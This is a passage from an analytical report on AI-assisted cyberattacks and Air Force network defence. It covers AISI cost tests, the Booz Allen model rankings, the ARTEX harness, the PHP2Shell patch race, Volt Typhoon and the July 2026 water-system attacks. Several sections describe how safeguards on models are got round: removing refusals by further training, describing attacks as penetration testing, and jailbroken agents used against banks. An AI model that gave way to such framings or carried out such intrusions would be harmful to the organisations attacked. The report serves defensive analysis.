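AISI also calculated the cost of a single attempt, limited to 100 million tokens, at one of its ranges. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

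The short problems allow a fairer comparison, because AISI counted only those that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem and GLM-5.2 $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.)

Low prices help most when an attacker does not care who the victim is, because the attacker can use 71 runs to try 71 organizations, and the weakest few will make the effort worthwhile. Against one well-built network, 71 runs may achieve no more than one if the model always gets stuck at the same step. Low prices therefore help criminals more than someone who wants to break into a particular Air Force network.

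The little evidence on real attacks fits this. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies' websites. Researchers estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000, or less than $50 per company.

### Why safeguards fail on downloaded models

A company with a closed model can read users' requests, screen them with a second program, ban accounts, strengthen its safeguards after an incident and withdraw the model. These measures all depend on requests passing through the company's servers. When an attacker runs a downloaded copy, the developer receives no requests and cannot recall the copy. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

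Downloadable models keep one safeguard, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests and this behavior is stored in the weights. But anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily by training the model further. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a problem, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), AISI asked again and did not need to retrain it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint study.

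The safeguards on closed models work better, though unevenly. Booz Allen Hamilton reports that OpenAI's general model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. According to Booz Allen's updated index (2026), by late October every American frontier provider that the firm tested restricted autonomous attacks. But models that refused to attack would still look for flaws in compiled software, which a person or another model could then exploit. Axios reported in July that underground markets sell "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been bypassed, as well as custom models and hacking services.

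### The software around the model

The index just mentioned, Booz Allen Hamilton's Cyber Weapon Index, is useful because its test network had some defenses, unlike AISI's early ranges. The first edition, published on 2 September 2026, tested nine American and nine Chinese models. Each controlled an attacking computer and issued one command at a time, with no menu of tools or supporting software. The target network ran Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organizations use to manage accounts and permissions. The models tried to take over the network both with and without a stolen employee login. Each model's final score is the average of its scores for progress through the intrusion and for finding flaws in compiled software.

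Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13; it got into the network but no further. The testers then gave "Claude Sonnet" a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it on task, and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. The 67 points are the difference between the two unaided scores, and Booz Allen published neither a score for Sonnet with the harness nor the number of attempts.

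The result is plausible, since a harness can keep notes, retry failed steps and stop a model from losing track of a long task. But it covers only one combination, and the firm that tested it has a commercial interest. The Next Web pointed out that Booz Allen launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, together with the index. The firm had not tested Chinese or open-weight models with well-tuned harnesses, although it wrote that its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations exist.

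Booz Allen Hamilton revised the rankings in an addendum in September, and by 28 October the index covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 was now first, having taken full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. American models held the top five places and nine of the top ten. The exception was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which came seventh and can run on a user's own computer, where no provider can screen its requests. It scored 70 for its progress through the intrusion, while the best Chinese score in the first edition was 47. In less than two months, an attacker with no access to an American company's service could obtain a model better at this part of the test than all of the original 18 models except Mythos, which scored 86.

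ARTEX is a harness that attackers have used in real intrusions. Meyers compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to its body, frame and wheels. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX passes the work to specialized agents that turn it into commands. It has no model of its own and can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's "Flash" models, which are cheap and show no noticeable safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. An earlier Flash model scored only 17 in Booz Allen's first edition, where it got into the network and then stopped. Attackers have used later Flash models with ARTEX to steal data from South Korean banks, which is good evidence that a cheap model's score without a harness can underestimate what it can do with one.

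ARTEX's developer took the original code offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90 percent) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Even so, withdrawing a popular harness seems to work no better than withdrawing open weights.

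### Restricted release and the fast followers

Anthropic has tried to keep its models' strongest hacking abilities away from attackers by limiting who can use them, as it did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported that approved users of Mythos Preview could move to a new restricted model, Mythos 5. OpenAI also has a trusted-access program.

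The case for restricting the most capable models is strongest for tasks where downloadable models lag furthest behind. Kimi K3 could not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the V8 flaws. In Booz Allen's first edition, only Mythos exploited a previously unseen flaw in a real software library. A criminal with an ordinary downloaded model does not yet have that ability, so Hensley's claim about "autonomous exploit chain creation" by non-state actors is weakest for chains that need flaws not yet public.

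The advantage is temporary. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe it is no longer possible to limit AI's powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. With a gap of four to seven months, a fix that takes the Air Force a year to install would arrive after the ability had spread.

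Some of the "fast followers" Hensley expects to build on the leaders' work may have copied it directly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. If he is right, copying brought Moonshot closer to the leaders but not past them. No test described here shows an open-weight model ahead of the best closed ones.

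Hensley's argument is stronger for harnesses. ARTEX's developer did not have to train a model, and its users can switch to a better one whenever any company releases it, so they benefit from the first movers' spending without having to match it. Attackers also don't need the best model in the world if the abilities models had last winter, at a few dollars a run, are enough for the networks they are targeting.

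### What low-skilled attackers have done

The clearest comparison of hacking with and without AI comes from Seoul, where police announced in October 2026 that they had arrested seven people over the theft of 8.2 million personal records. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, had studied arts and sports and said he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. According to the Taiwanese news report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), the thefts began in September 2025, and he started using an AI coding agent and ARTEX at the end of August 2026. Of the roughly 90 organizations he broke into, 60 were in the 44 days after he started using these tools. That leaves about 30 in the preceding year, so his rate rose about sixteenfold.

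Police said that attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking group. AI may not explain all of the increase, since the hacker had also had a year's practice and might have picked easier victims. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that he had worked for a security company, where he carried out mock attacks. His case shows that AI can replace a trained hacker's colleagues, but it doesn't show that someone without training could do the same with AI.

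Two other cases are closer to what Hensley described. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice broke into 14 companies using AI agents for the technical work, but left serious gaps in his own security. In November, the security firm SOCRadar described a French speaker with little technical skill who used a jailbroken agent against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. Researchers found him because he had left his instructions and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server, according to *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026).

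That attacker typed 1,801 instructions in nine days, or about 200 a day, and his agent sent its model 5,779 requests, about three per instruction. So the agent had replaced his technical knowledge but still needed a good deal of his attention. Careless attackers are easier to catch and study, so the public cases probably make AI-assisted amateurs look clumsier than they are on average.

Investigators often cannot tell how skilled an attacker is. After attacks on at least five South Korean lenders in the autumn of 2026, CrowdStrike suspected a single Chinese speaker who was after money. This person had used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and run other companies' models inside Claude Code. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the main clue was a résumé the attacker had asked the AI to draft for a 26-year-old security researcher, but an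 earlier entry gave a birth date that would have made the person 19. Police had not ruled out an organized group.

Early damage figures can also be wrong. The FBI first wrote that an attack on users of ConnectWise Cloud Backup had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The later wording in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

Some security specialists are more cautious than Meyers was about intent. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, on a campaign against a common brand of firewall, concludes that AI makes attackers more efficient at scale but does not replace technical skill in exploitation. Meyers also said that AI tools had invented no new types of vulnerability and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the FBI found in its notice of 5 December that people still choose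 the targets and supervise the attacks. The Air Force is therefore more likely to face many competent, ordinary attacks than many amateurs with secret exploits. Such attacks threaten the contractors and utilities around its bases more than its best-guarded networks.

AI makes even ordinary attacks harder to prioritize. Defenders have usually judged how dangerous intruders are by the sophistication and range of their techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in Anthropic's study of 832 misused accounts, found that AI makes this method less reliable. An amateur with a good AI harness and a professional spy may look much the same in the first hour of an intrusion, when a monitoring team has to decide which alert to handle first.

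## Harden: monitoring, threat hunting and outdated equipment

Harden, the plan's first line of effort, includes the teams that have to decide which alert to handle first. Hensley called it the command's "bread and butter" in Montgomery, Breaking Defense reported. Most of it is monitoring and threat hunting that his airmen were doing before AI became a concern. The main weakness is equipment so old that nobody makes patches for it any more. Good monitoring may catch an intruder on such a machine, but it won't fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

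### From an alert to a hunt

If a computer in a base's supply office connects at three in the morning to a foreign server it has never contacted, a network sensor records the connection, and software compares it with normal traffic and rates how serious it looks. *Meet USAF's Most Widely Spread Cyber Weapon System* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2018) describes this step at the gateways between Air Force networks and the outside world, where the monitoring system sorted suspicious activity into nine levels of severity, handled some of it automatically and passed the rest to a person.

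That person works for a cybersecurity service provider (CSSP), a military unit despite its commercial-sounding name. The analyst must determine whether the connection is an attack, a fault or an employee doing something unusual. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Cyberspace Defense* lists research into past traffic among the monitoring tasks, so an analyst could check whether the same foreign server appeared last month. If the connection looks hostile, the CSSP starts incident response, for example by disconnecting the computer and resetting its user's password. A CSSP may also respond to an intelligence report before any sensor has detected anything, as Hensley told the AFA panel in 2025.

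The CSSP may deal with that one computer and still not know whether the intruder has reached others. The command can then send a cyber protection team (CPT), which concentrates on one network and has more specialized tools. The team looks for all the footholds the intruder has left, removes them and fixes the weaknesses that allowed them.

A CPT can also hunt without an alert, which is important against a group like Volt Typhoon. According to Breaking Defense, the group is known for "living off the land", or using legitimate tools already on the victim's system. A sensor looking for malicious software therefore finds none, and each command could have come from an administrator. Hensley said in 2025 that the group had had access to American infrastructure for five years. Hunters assume that someone is already inside and look for things that don't fit, such as an administrator's account that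 is active while its owner is on leave.

Monitoring and hunting therefore suit different opponents. A criminal who starts spreading through the network within half an hour of getting in will often finish before a CPT assembles, so only the CSSP, or software acting for it, can respond in time. CPTs are more useful against spies who may stay in the network for months or years without triggering an alert.

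### Two wings with one mission

The CSSPs belong to the 688th Cyberspace Wing and the CPTs to the 67th. This separation has some logic, since CSSPs monitor everything continuously, in shifts, while a CPT hunts on one network and then leaves. But it means that one wing has to hand a case to the other in the middle of an intrusion.

Information can get lost both when a CPT arrives and when it leaves. Without the CSSP's records, the CPT has to learn what is normal on the network before it can recognize unusual activity. When the CPT leaves, the CSSP needs to know exactly what the CPT found, because the same intruder may be using the same technique at another base.

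Hensley said in 2025 that the campaign plan "better synchronizes the nexus between our persistent monitoring and our point defense", according to AFCEA. In the published accounts he does not explain how, for example whether one commander will direct both kinds of unit or whether they will share a list of cases. Better handovers would help against any intruder, human or AI, but not in the first minutes of an attack, when the CSSP is on its own.

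### Sensors and the data they produce

Coordination would be easier if both groups used the same equipment, and the Air Force has been trying to build it. The Integrated Defensive Cyberspace System (IDCS), which Hensley tends to call the "integrated defense cyber system", was described in a notice to industry as a single architecture for all of the Air Force's defensive cyber forces (Cooper, 2023). It would replace several older tools, including a hunting system and a set of portable kits. Breaking Defense's *Air Force’s new cloud-based cyber defense system to protect ‘soft underbelly’* (2024) explains that airmen could share data from the older tools, but not through a cloud system that other bases could use.

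Hensley told the AFA audience that the system would place several tiers of sensors at every base. Tier-one sensors protect the whole base, while smaller tier-three sensors protect individual weapon systems and command-and-control platforms. He did not describe the middle tier.

The inner sensors are needed because a sensor at the edge of a base records only traffic that crosses the edge, so it misses an intruder who moves from the supply office's computer to another one in the same building. A small sensor next to a weapon system has a better chance of catching that movement, which is often the last sign before the intruder reaches something important.

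According to the Air Force's notice, each kit is either a fixed rack of servers or a smaller mobile unit, and it collects and condenses data on site. A cloud platform controls the kits and lets the CSSPs' operations center manage the software on all of them. The data then goes to a central Air Force store, where analysts can combine it with information from elsewhere. This can help them detect attacks, because a failed login that means very little at one base is probably an attack if it also occurs at forty bases within an hour.

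Hensley says the service needs a "sensor strategy" because of cost. He told Breaking Defense in 2024 that covering the whole network with sensors would be "cost prohibitive" and that his goal was two kits per base. Before installing them, airmen have to do a "terrain analysis", studying the network to find the points that most need watching. The analysis can go out of date whenever someone adds a machine or changes a connection, and it has to be at least as current as the map that an attacker's AI agent keeps.

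He wants a "data strategy" because the sensors already produce more than people can read. In 2024 he told C4ISRNET that the command received about 2.5 million alerts of possible break-ins a day, and that people were still involved in much of the processing. At that rate, about 50,000 alerts would arrive in 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike gives as the average breakout time for criminals. At one minute per alert, reading a day's alerts would take more than 5,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

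"We're not going to mass our way out of this," Hensley said. Even if software discarded 99.9 percent of the alerts, 2,500 a day would remain, or one every 35 seconds. A stricter filter would leave fewer alerts but be more likely to discard a real attack. Hensley wants software, possibly including AI, to do this first sorting. This would include "metadata analysis", which examines which machines communicated, when and how much, but not what they sent. Without better sorting, each new tier of sensors could make the most important alert harder to find.

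The new system is late. According to the 2023 notice, the Air Force was expected to award an integration contract by the end of that year. In 2024 Breaking Defense judged the program behind schedule, and Hensley said the timetable depended on "sustained funding". The Air Force still placed a $12.7 million order with the company Defense Unicorns in February 2025 to support the system's software platform until September 2026.

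A little over two months after that order, the service asked industry which companies could develop, install and maintain a platform "similar to the IDCS", and also keep the older systems running. U.S. Air Force's *Integrated Defensive Cyberspace System* (2025) first gave companies nine days to reply, but the Air Force later moved the deadline to the end of September 2025. The inquiry was market research into who might be able to do much of the work, and it committed the service to nothing. The Air Force closed it only on 11 May 2026, nearly three years after the first notice and three months before Hensley's speech.

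### Equipment past the end of support

Hensley wanted to spend an extra million dollars in 2025 on outdated equipment that he called "end of life, end of service", meaning its makers no longer support it. If someone discovers a flaw in unsupported software, the maker will not patch it, leaving what Hensley called "a wide open hole in your security gate". Unsupported hardware also gets slow and hard to replace.

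He said the bill for the Air Force and Space Force was $9 billion "a couple of years ago", and admitted that a million dollars would cover very little of it. The $9 billion figure probably dates from about 2023, and he gave no newer one. The bill may have fallen since then if the services replaced a lot of equipment, or risen as more products reached the end of support.

For a sense of scale, MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon asked for nearly $20.5 billion for all its cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, up from about $15.1 billion in 2026. The $9 billion would be 44 percent of the larger sum, which also has to pay for offensive operations and research across every service. (The comparison is rough, since replacement computers can come out of other budgets and the Air Force would spread the cost over several years.)

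The cost of replacing outdated equipment is also a poor measure of the danger it poses. An old router at the edge of a network might cost a few thousand dollars and let an intruder into everything behind it, while a much more expensive machine with no outside connection might pose little danger. To spend well, the Air Force has to know which of its unsupported machines an attacker can reach, which takes the same knowledge of the network that it needs to place sensors.

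Faster discovery of flaws makes unsupported equipment more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers develop four working exploits a year for a product and a base takes a month to install each patch. The base is then exposed for up to four months of the year. If AI raises the number of exploits to twelve, the base could be exposed all year, but patching in ten days would bring the maximum back to about four months. An unsupported product gets no patches, so its exposure begins with the first exploit and lasts until someone replaces or disconnects the machine. Faster discovery makes that exposure begin sooner.

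AI also weakens the protection that old systems had because few attackers bothered to study obscure or outdated software. Specialists' time was better spent on popular software. AI models reduce the specialist time needed, so more of this older or obscure software is now worth examining. Attackers who study the patches for newer products also learn about the old versions, which often contain the same code.

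The same technology could help the owner of an old system, such as by writing a patch when the manufacturer won't. The owner would need access to the source code and the right to change it, and someone would have to test that the patch doesn't break a weapon system. Otherwise the owner can isolate the machine or monitor it more closely. This makes more work for the CSSPs, which replacing the machine would avoid.

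### The race to patch PHP

Two months after Hensley's speech, defenders worldwide had to rush to fix flaws that AI had helped expose in PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70 percent of websites. The security industry called the flaws PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker without an account run programs on someone else's server.

One of the two flaws involved PHP's limit on how much memory a single request can use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that hit this limit at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data behind. PHP could later treat that data as valid and corrupt its own memory.

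Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's developers had known of this problem since an outside audit in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to run code, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down, so work stalled for months. In 2026 researchers began scanning PHP with services from Anthropic and OpenAI. The security firm Calif, which had working exploits, reported both flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

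PHP had few people to deal with this. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) reported in September that AI tools had brought an "influx" of reports, many about problems that were worth fixing but not security vulnerabilities. The foundation took on an extra engineer for a short time to work through them. Much like the Air Force's analysts, its staff had to find the urgent cases among a growing number of less urgent ones.

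The developers spent ten weeks preparing a fix in secret and giving it to large web hosts in advance, so that much of the internet could update at once. In the last few days, rumors spread on social media and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit at work, so the foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. That morning another firm, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study it.

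Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. It is quite plausible that they found them independently, since several groups of defenders had done so with similar tools. Even an organization that patched immediately would have been exposed for those four days.

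On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ reported that many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed correctly. An organization with an accurate software inventory could have known in advance whether it ran PHP.

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that "mass activity" began soon after the patches came out. This first round of attacks did not lead to many successful break-ins. By 30 October Whittaker, who had expected mass hacking, wrote that defenders had largely averted it. He gave much of the credit to the coordinated release, but also thought defenders had been lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit.

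By December some people wondered whether the alarm had been excessive, and Irei (2026) raised the question in the headline of *PHP2Shell postmortem*. There was no disaster, but large hosts had patched early and many vulnerable sites were offline when the danger was greatest, so nobody knows how bad the attacks would have been if defenders had responded more slowly.

The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, leaving users of older, unsupported versions without a fix. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a service that examines suspicious files, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 percent, showed a version past the end of support. Only 85,000 showed the newest releases available just before the emergency. These counts include visible servers that were not confirmed to be vulnerable, and some servers hide their version. Cisco's security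 researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

Even careful administrators had to patch again within a month. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public two days after the October release. Its fix was still on the way on the morning of 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), so attackers could read about the flaw for nearly four weeks while users had no official patch.

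The Air Force could copy some of what worked in October by keeping an inventory of its software, arranging to receive important fixes early and practicing installing them quickly. Taking unpatched systems offline, which protected many websites, would be much harder to copy. A company that takes its website down for a day loses some sales and gets some complaints, but the Air Force cannot casually switch off the network it uses to move spare parts or send orders to its nuclear forces. If such a network depends on unsupported software, the command may have to keep it running with a publicly known flaw.

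## Deliberate Defense: choosing which networks to protect first

Air Forces Cyber has too few sensors, analysts and hunting teams to watch every network closely, including those it can neither patch nor switch off. The plan's second line of effort, Deliberate Defense, is about where to put these resources. The official description in Guzman is one line: "Focus and prioritize the defense of key networks and critical infrastructure." In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, Hensley listed nuclear command and control, global logistics and critical infrastructure as priorities. Neither account ranks the three.

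Hensley had explained some of the reasoning on a panel in September 2025, according to the transcript AFA published. He said China had been studying American forces since the 1991 Gulf War and knew what they relied on. In his view, the United States would have the upper hand if a war escalated to nuclear weapons, so an enemy would look for weaknesses in the communications that control them. It would also look for weaknesses in the logistics networks that get forces to a distant war. He also named the networks that control satellites, which do not appear in the published accounts of the 2026 plan.

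Critical infrastructure is by far the broadest of the three. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems alone (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The command can't treat them all as priorities, so it needs a way to tell which ones its missions depend on.

### Tracing a mission back to its sources

The command uses mission thread defense, the earlier work from which the plan grew. Defenders start with a mission and protect everything it depends on. In Breaking Defense, a spokesperson listed hardware, software, data and programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, among the things to protect. Defenders then rank each system by what would stop if it failed, so a fuel pump's controller can matter more than a general's email.

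Take a fighter that has to leave at six in the morning, refuel from a tanker aircraft on the way and strike a target. Brig. Gen. Joy Kaczor, who helps run communications and cyber systems on the Air Force's headquarters staff, mentioned most of what such a flight needs on the 2025 panel. Its thread might look like this:

- Fuel: electric pumps move fuel from the base's storage tanks to the aircraft or to a truck, and a PLC controls the pumps. A commercial supplier refills the tanks.
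- Power: the pumps, hangars and computers run on electricity from a civilian utility. Generators take over if the supply fails, for as long as they have fuel of their own.
- Communications: the pilot's orders come in the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft their missions. It may reach the base over a commercial company's lines.
- Data: the pilot needs the target's latest position and the time and place to meet the tanker, and the ground crew needs the aircraft's maintenance records. These can come from separate systems, some of them classified.

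Suppose an intruder locks the fuel crew out of the pump controller. The aircraft are undamaged, the power is on and the orders have arrived, but the crew can't fill the tanks. Some aircraft can still leave, though late, if the crew can work the pumps by hand or has fuel trucks already loaded, but otherwise none can leave.

Tracing the thread can also show that a backup would fail at the same time as the equipment it backs up. Suppose, for illustration, that a pump fails on one day in 20. If a second pump fails just as often but independently, the base would be without fuel on only one day in 400. But if a single controller runs both pumps and fails on one day in 20, both pumps stop on those days. An equipment list would show two pumps whether or not they share a controller.

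In *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an essay for an Air Force contest, Technical Sergeant Freddie Morales Torres (2026), an Air Force cyber specialist, argues that every other dependency relies on power and communications. Morales Torres also says that no organization keeps a combined map of which power grids, telephone companies and water systems serve which bases and where foreign intruders have got into them. This is one airman's view, and a classified map might exist. But Kaczor also described mapping these dependencies as work still to do. She said exercises could not keep "white carding" communications, which means assuming on paper that they work.

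The map will also keep growing. The Air Force plans to spread its aircraft over many small airfields in wartime, so that a few missile strikes cannot destroy them all. Morales Torres points out that each airfield adds its own power, communications and supply lines to the map.

### The utility outside the fence

Many of these threads extend beyond the base. Hensley said discussions of base defense were always about drones and missiles, although bases rely on public utilities that an enemy could attack through a network. After such an attack, he said, a base would have "a week, maybe two weeks of generator power" to keep its missions going.

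He did not say how he arrived at this figure, and it probably varies widely between bases. It also covers only electricity, and generators cannot replace a failed water supply. During a long outage, they also need fuel deliveries from outside. Two weeks would be plenty if the utility only had to regain control of its computers, but may be too short if an attacker has damaged heavy equipment that takes months to replace.

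The Air Force can't simply order a utility to improve its security. Private companies own more than 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, and Morales Torres writes that no standing authority requires the military to take control of civilian infrastructure networks. So the command is trying to reach voluntary deals called cooperative research and development agreements. Hensley described three kinds:

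- Sharing intelligence: the command tells a utility what an enemy is doing in the utility's network.
- Sharing methods: the command passes on what has worked for finding and removing intruders.
- Placing sensors: the utility lets the Air Force put its own sensors on the utility's systems and monitor them continuously.

Intelligence is useful only if the utility can act on it. Morales Torres calls this a translation problem, because military analysts describe an attacker's techniques while a utility measures its security against compliance standards. A secret briefing on those techniques may not tell an engineer which setting to change.

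With sensors in place, the Air Force could see an attack on a base's power supply as it developed, but Hensley said this kind of agreement was "a little bit trickier" because of the responsibilities and authorities of the Department of Homeland Security. That civilian department leads federal help to infrastructure owners, mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It may now have less help to give, because the Trump administration has cut the federal cybersecurity workforce, McLaughlin reports. California's emergency services office said the cuts had weakened threat intelligence and technical support.

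Hensley would get around the legal difficulty by using the National Guard, which he said has the authority to do this work. Guard members can serve under their state's governor (through Title 32 of federal law, for example) or the president (through Title 10). A governor can therefore send them to help a local organization without putting the regular military in charge. Minnesota's governor did so in April 2026, when ransomware hit Winona County for the second time that year. The Guard sent 15 specialists, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*.

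The Guard may be too small to respond to a large attack. If each victim needs 15 specialists, a state would need 450 to respond to attacks on 30 places at once. In a war, the president might also call up the same people for federal duty when local utilities needed them most.

Hensley has not said publicly how many agreements the command has signed or which bases they cover, so it is unclear whether the utilities that support the most important missions are taking part.

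### Volt Typhoon

The command worries about utilities mainly because of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group. American agencies had concluded by February 2024 that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) says its victims included organizations on Guam, which has an American bomber base that would be important in a war over Taiwan.

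The advisory describes the group's usual method. The group first studies the organization's network and staff, then gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or remote-access device. Once inside, it obtains an administrator's password and logs in to the server that manages everyone's accounts. It copies the account database from that server and probably cracks the scrambled passwords on its own machines. It then uses those passwords to look for a way from the office network (IT) to the equipment that controls pumps and switches (OT).

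Then it does little more than return to check that its access still works, though in one case it probably copied the account database from three servers over four years. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, so a monitoring team that looked only for late-night logins would have missed it.

The agencies inferred the group's purpose from this behavior with "high confidence" because its choice of targets and long silences did not fit ordinary spying. They had less evidence of access to physical systems. Most of the break-ins they saw were on office networks, although in one confirmed case the group reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The advisory says such access could let the group interfere with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls.

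Volt Typhoon kept attacking American utilities after the advisory and through 2025, according to findings by Dragos, an OT security company, reported in The Record. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said there were compromised sites that "we will never find". Dragos sells protection against such intruders, but if Lee is right, the Air Force has to assume that some of the utilities it depends on are already compromised. This is a good reason to rank networks, because hunters who can't search everywhere should start where an undiscovered intruder could do the most damage.

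The group did not need AI for any of this, and Hensley's warning about attacks that take minutes or seconds does not describe the group's attacks well. AI could still help such a group, since much of its work is patient upkeep that an agent could do for many more victims at once.

### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

Someone openly attacked American water controls in the month before Hensley's speech. On Monday 27 July, attackers stopped the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, by shutting down its controls. For a time, the town had only the water already in its tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Braham's plant was one of more than 30 water systems attacked in the state over two days, but most of those communities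 kept their normal service.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) explains that the attackers found PLCs they could reach over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. The severity of the disruption depended partly on whether a utility's staff could run the plant by hand.

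SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA's August count of more than 100 targeted systems was the first federal figure for the attacks, which had reached at least 12 states. The headline is slightly wrong because CISA counted systems, and one utility may own several.

In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) reported notices to boil drinking water and plants that had to keep running by hand. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which may be true of the country as a whole. The alert warned that even utilities with good security should check for unrecorded cellular modems installed by contractors. A base that traces its threads only on paper could miss such a modem.

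By mid-August the government had not publicly named a culprit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) cites several officials who said intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran was showing it could "shut off water to our military assets". None of these accounts identifies a base that lost its water, so Braun's explanation of the motive is a guess.

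Later attacks could be harder to notice. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, had spent 18 months building tools to rewrite the instructions in PLCs and fake the readings that operators see. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) says American water utilities were among its targets. The staff in Braham knew at once that something was wrong because the pump had stopped. If their readings had been faked, they might not have known until the tower ran dry.

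### Training people to defend physical systems

The Air Force needs people who understand this equipment, because the usual responses to an intrusion can do harm in OT. If an analyst disconnects a controller, as they would an infected office computer, the pump it runs may stop. Patching is also harder. A former technology chief for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify each fix, the plant may have to shut down to install it, and sometimes no fix exists.

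In September 2026 Guzman reported that, to address this, the command had worked with US Cyber Command to write a new qualification record for OT defenders in two months instead of the usual 18. The command plans to offer the certification to the other services. It is also setting up a school for OT defenders and using the Joint Electric Power Range, where defenders can train against live attacks on a simulated power system.

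It took two months to write and introduce the standard, but that doesn't mean the Air Force now trains people nine times faster. The release doesn't include the number of people who have qualified or the date of the school's first class. The range may be the most useful of the three, because nobody can safely practice on the substation that powers a real base. Defenders will need the practice, since an AI model has already completed an attack on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network.

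### What a ranking leaves exposed

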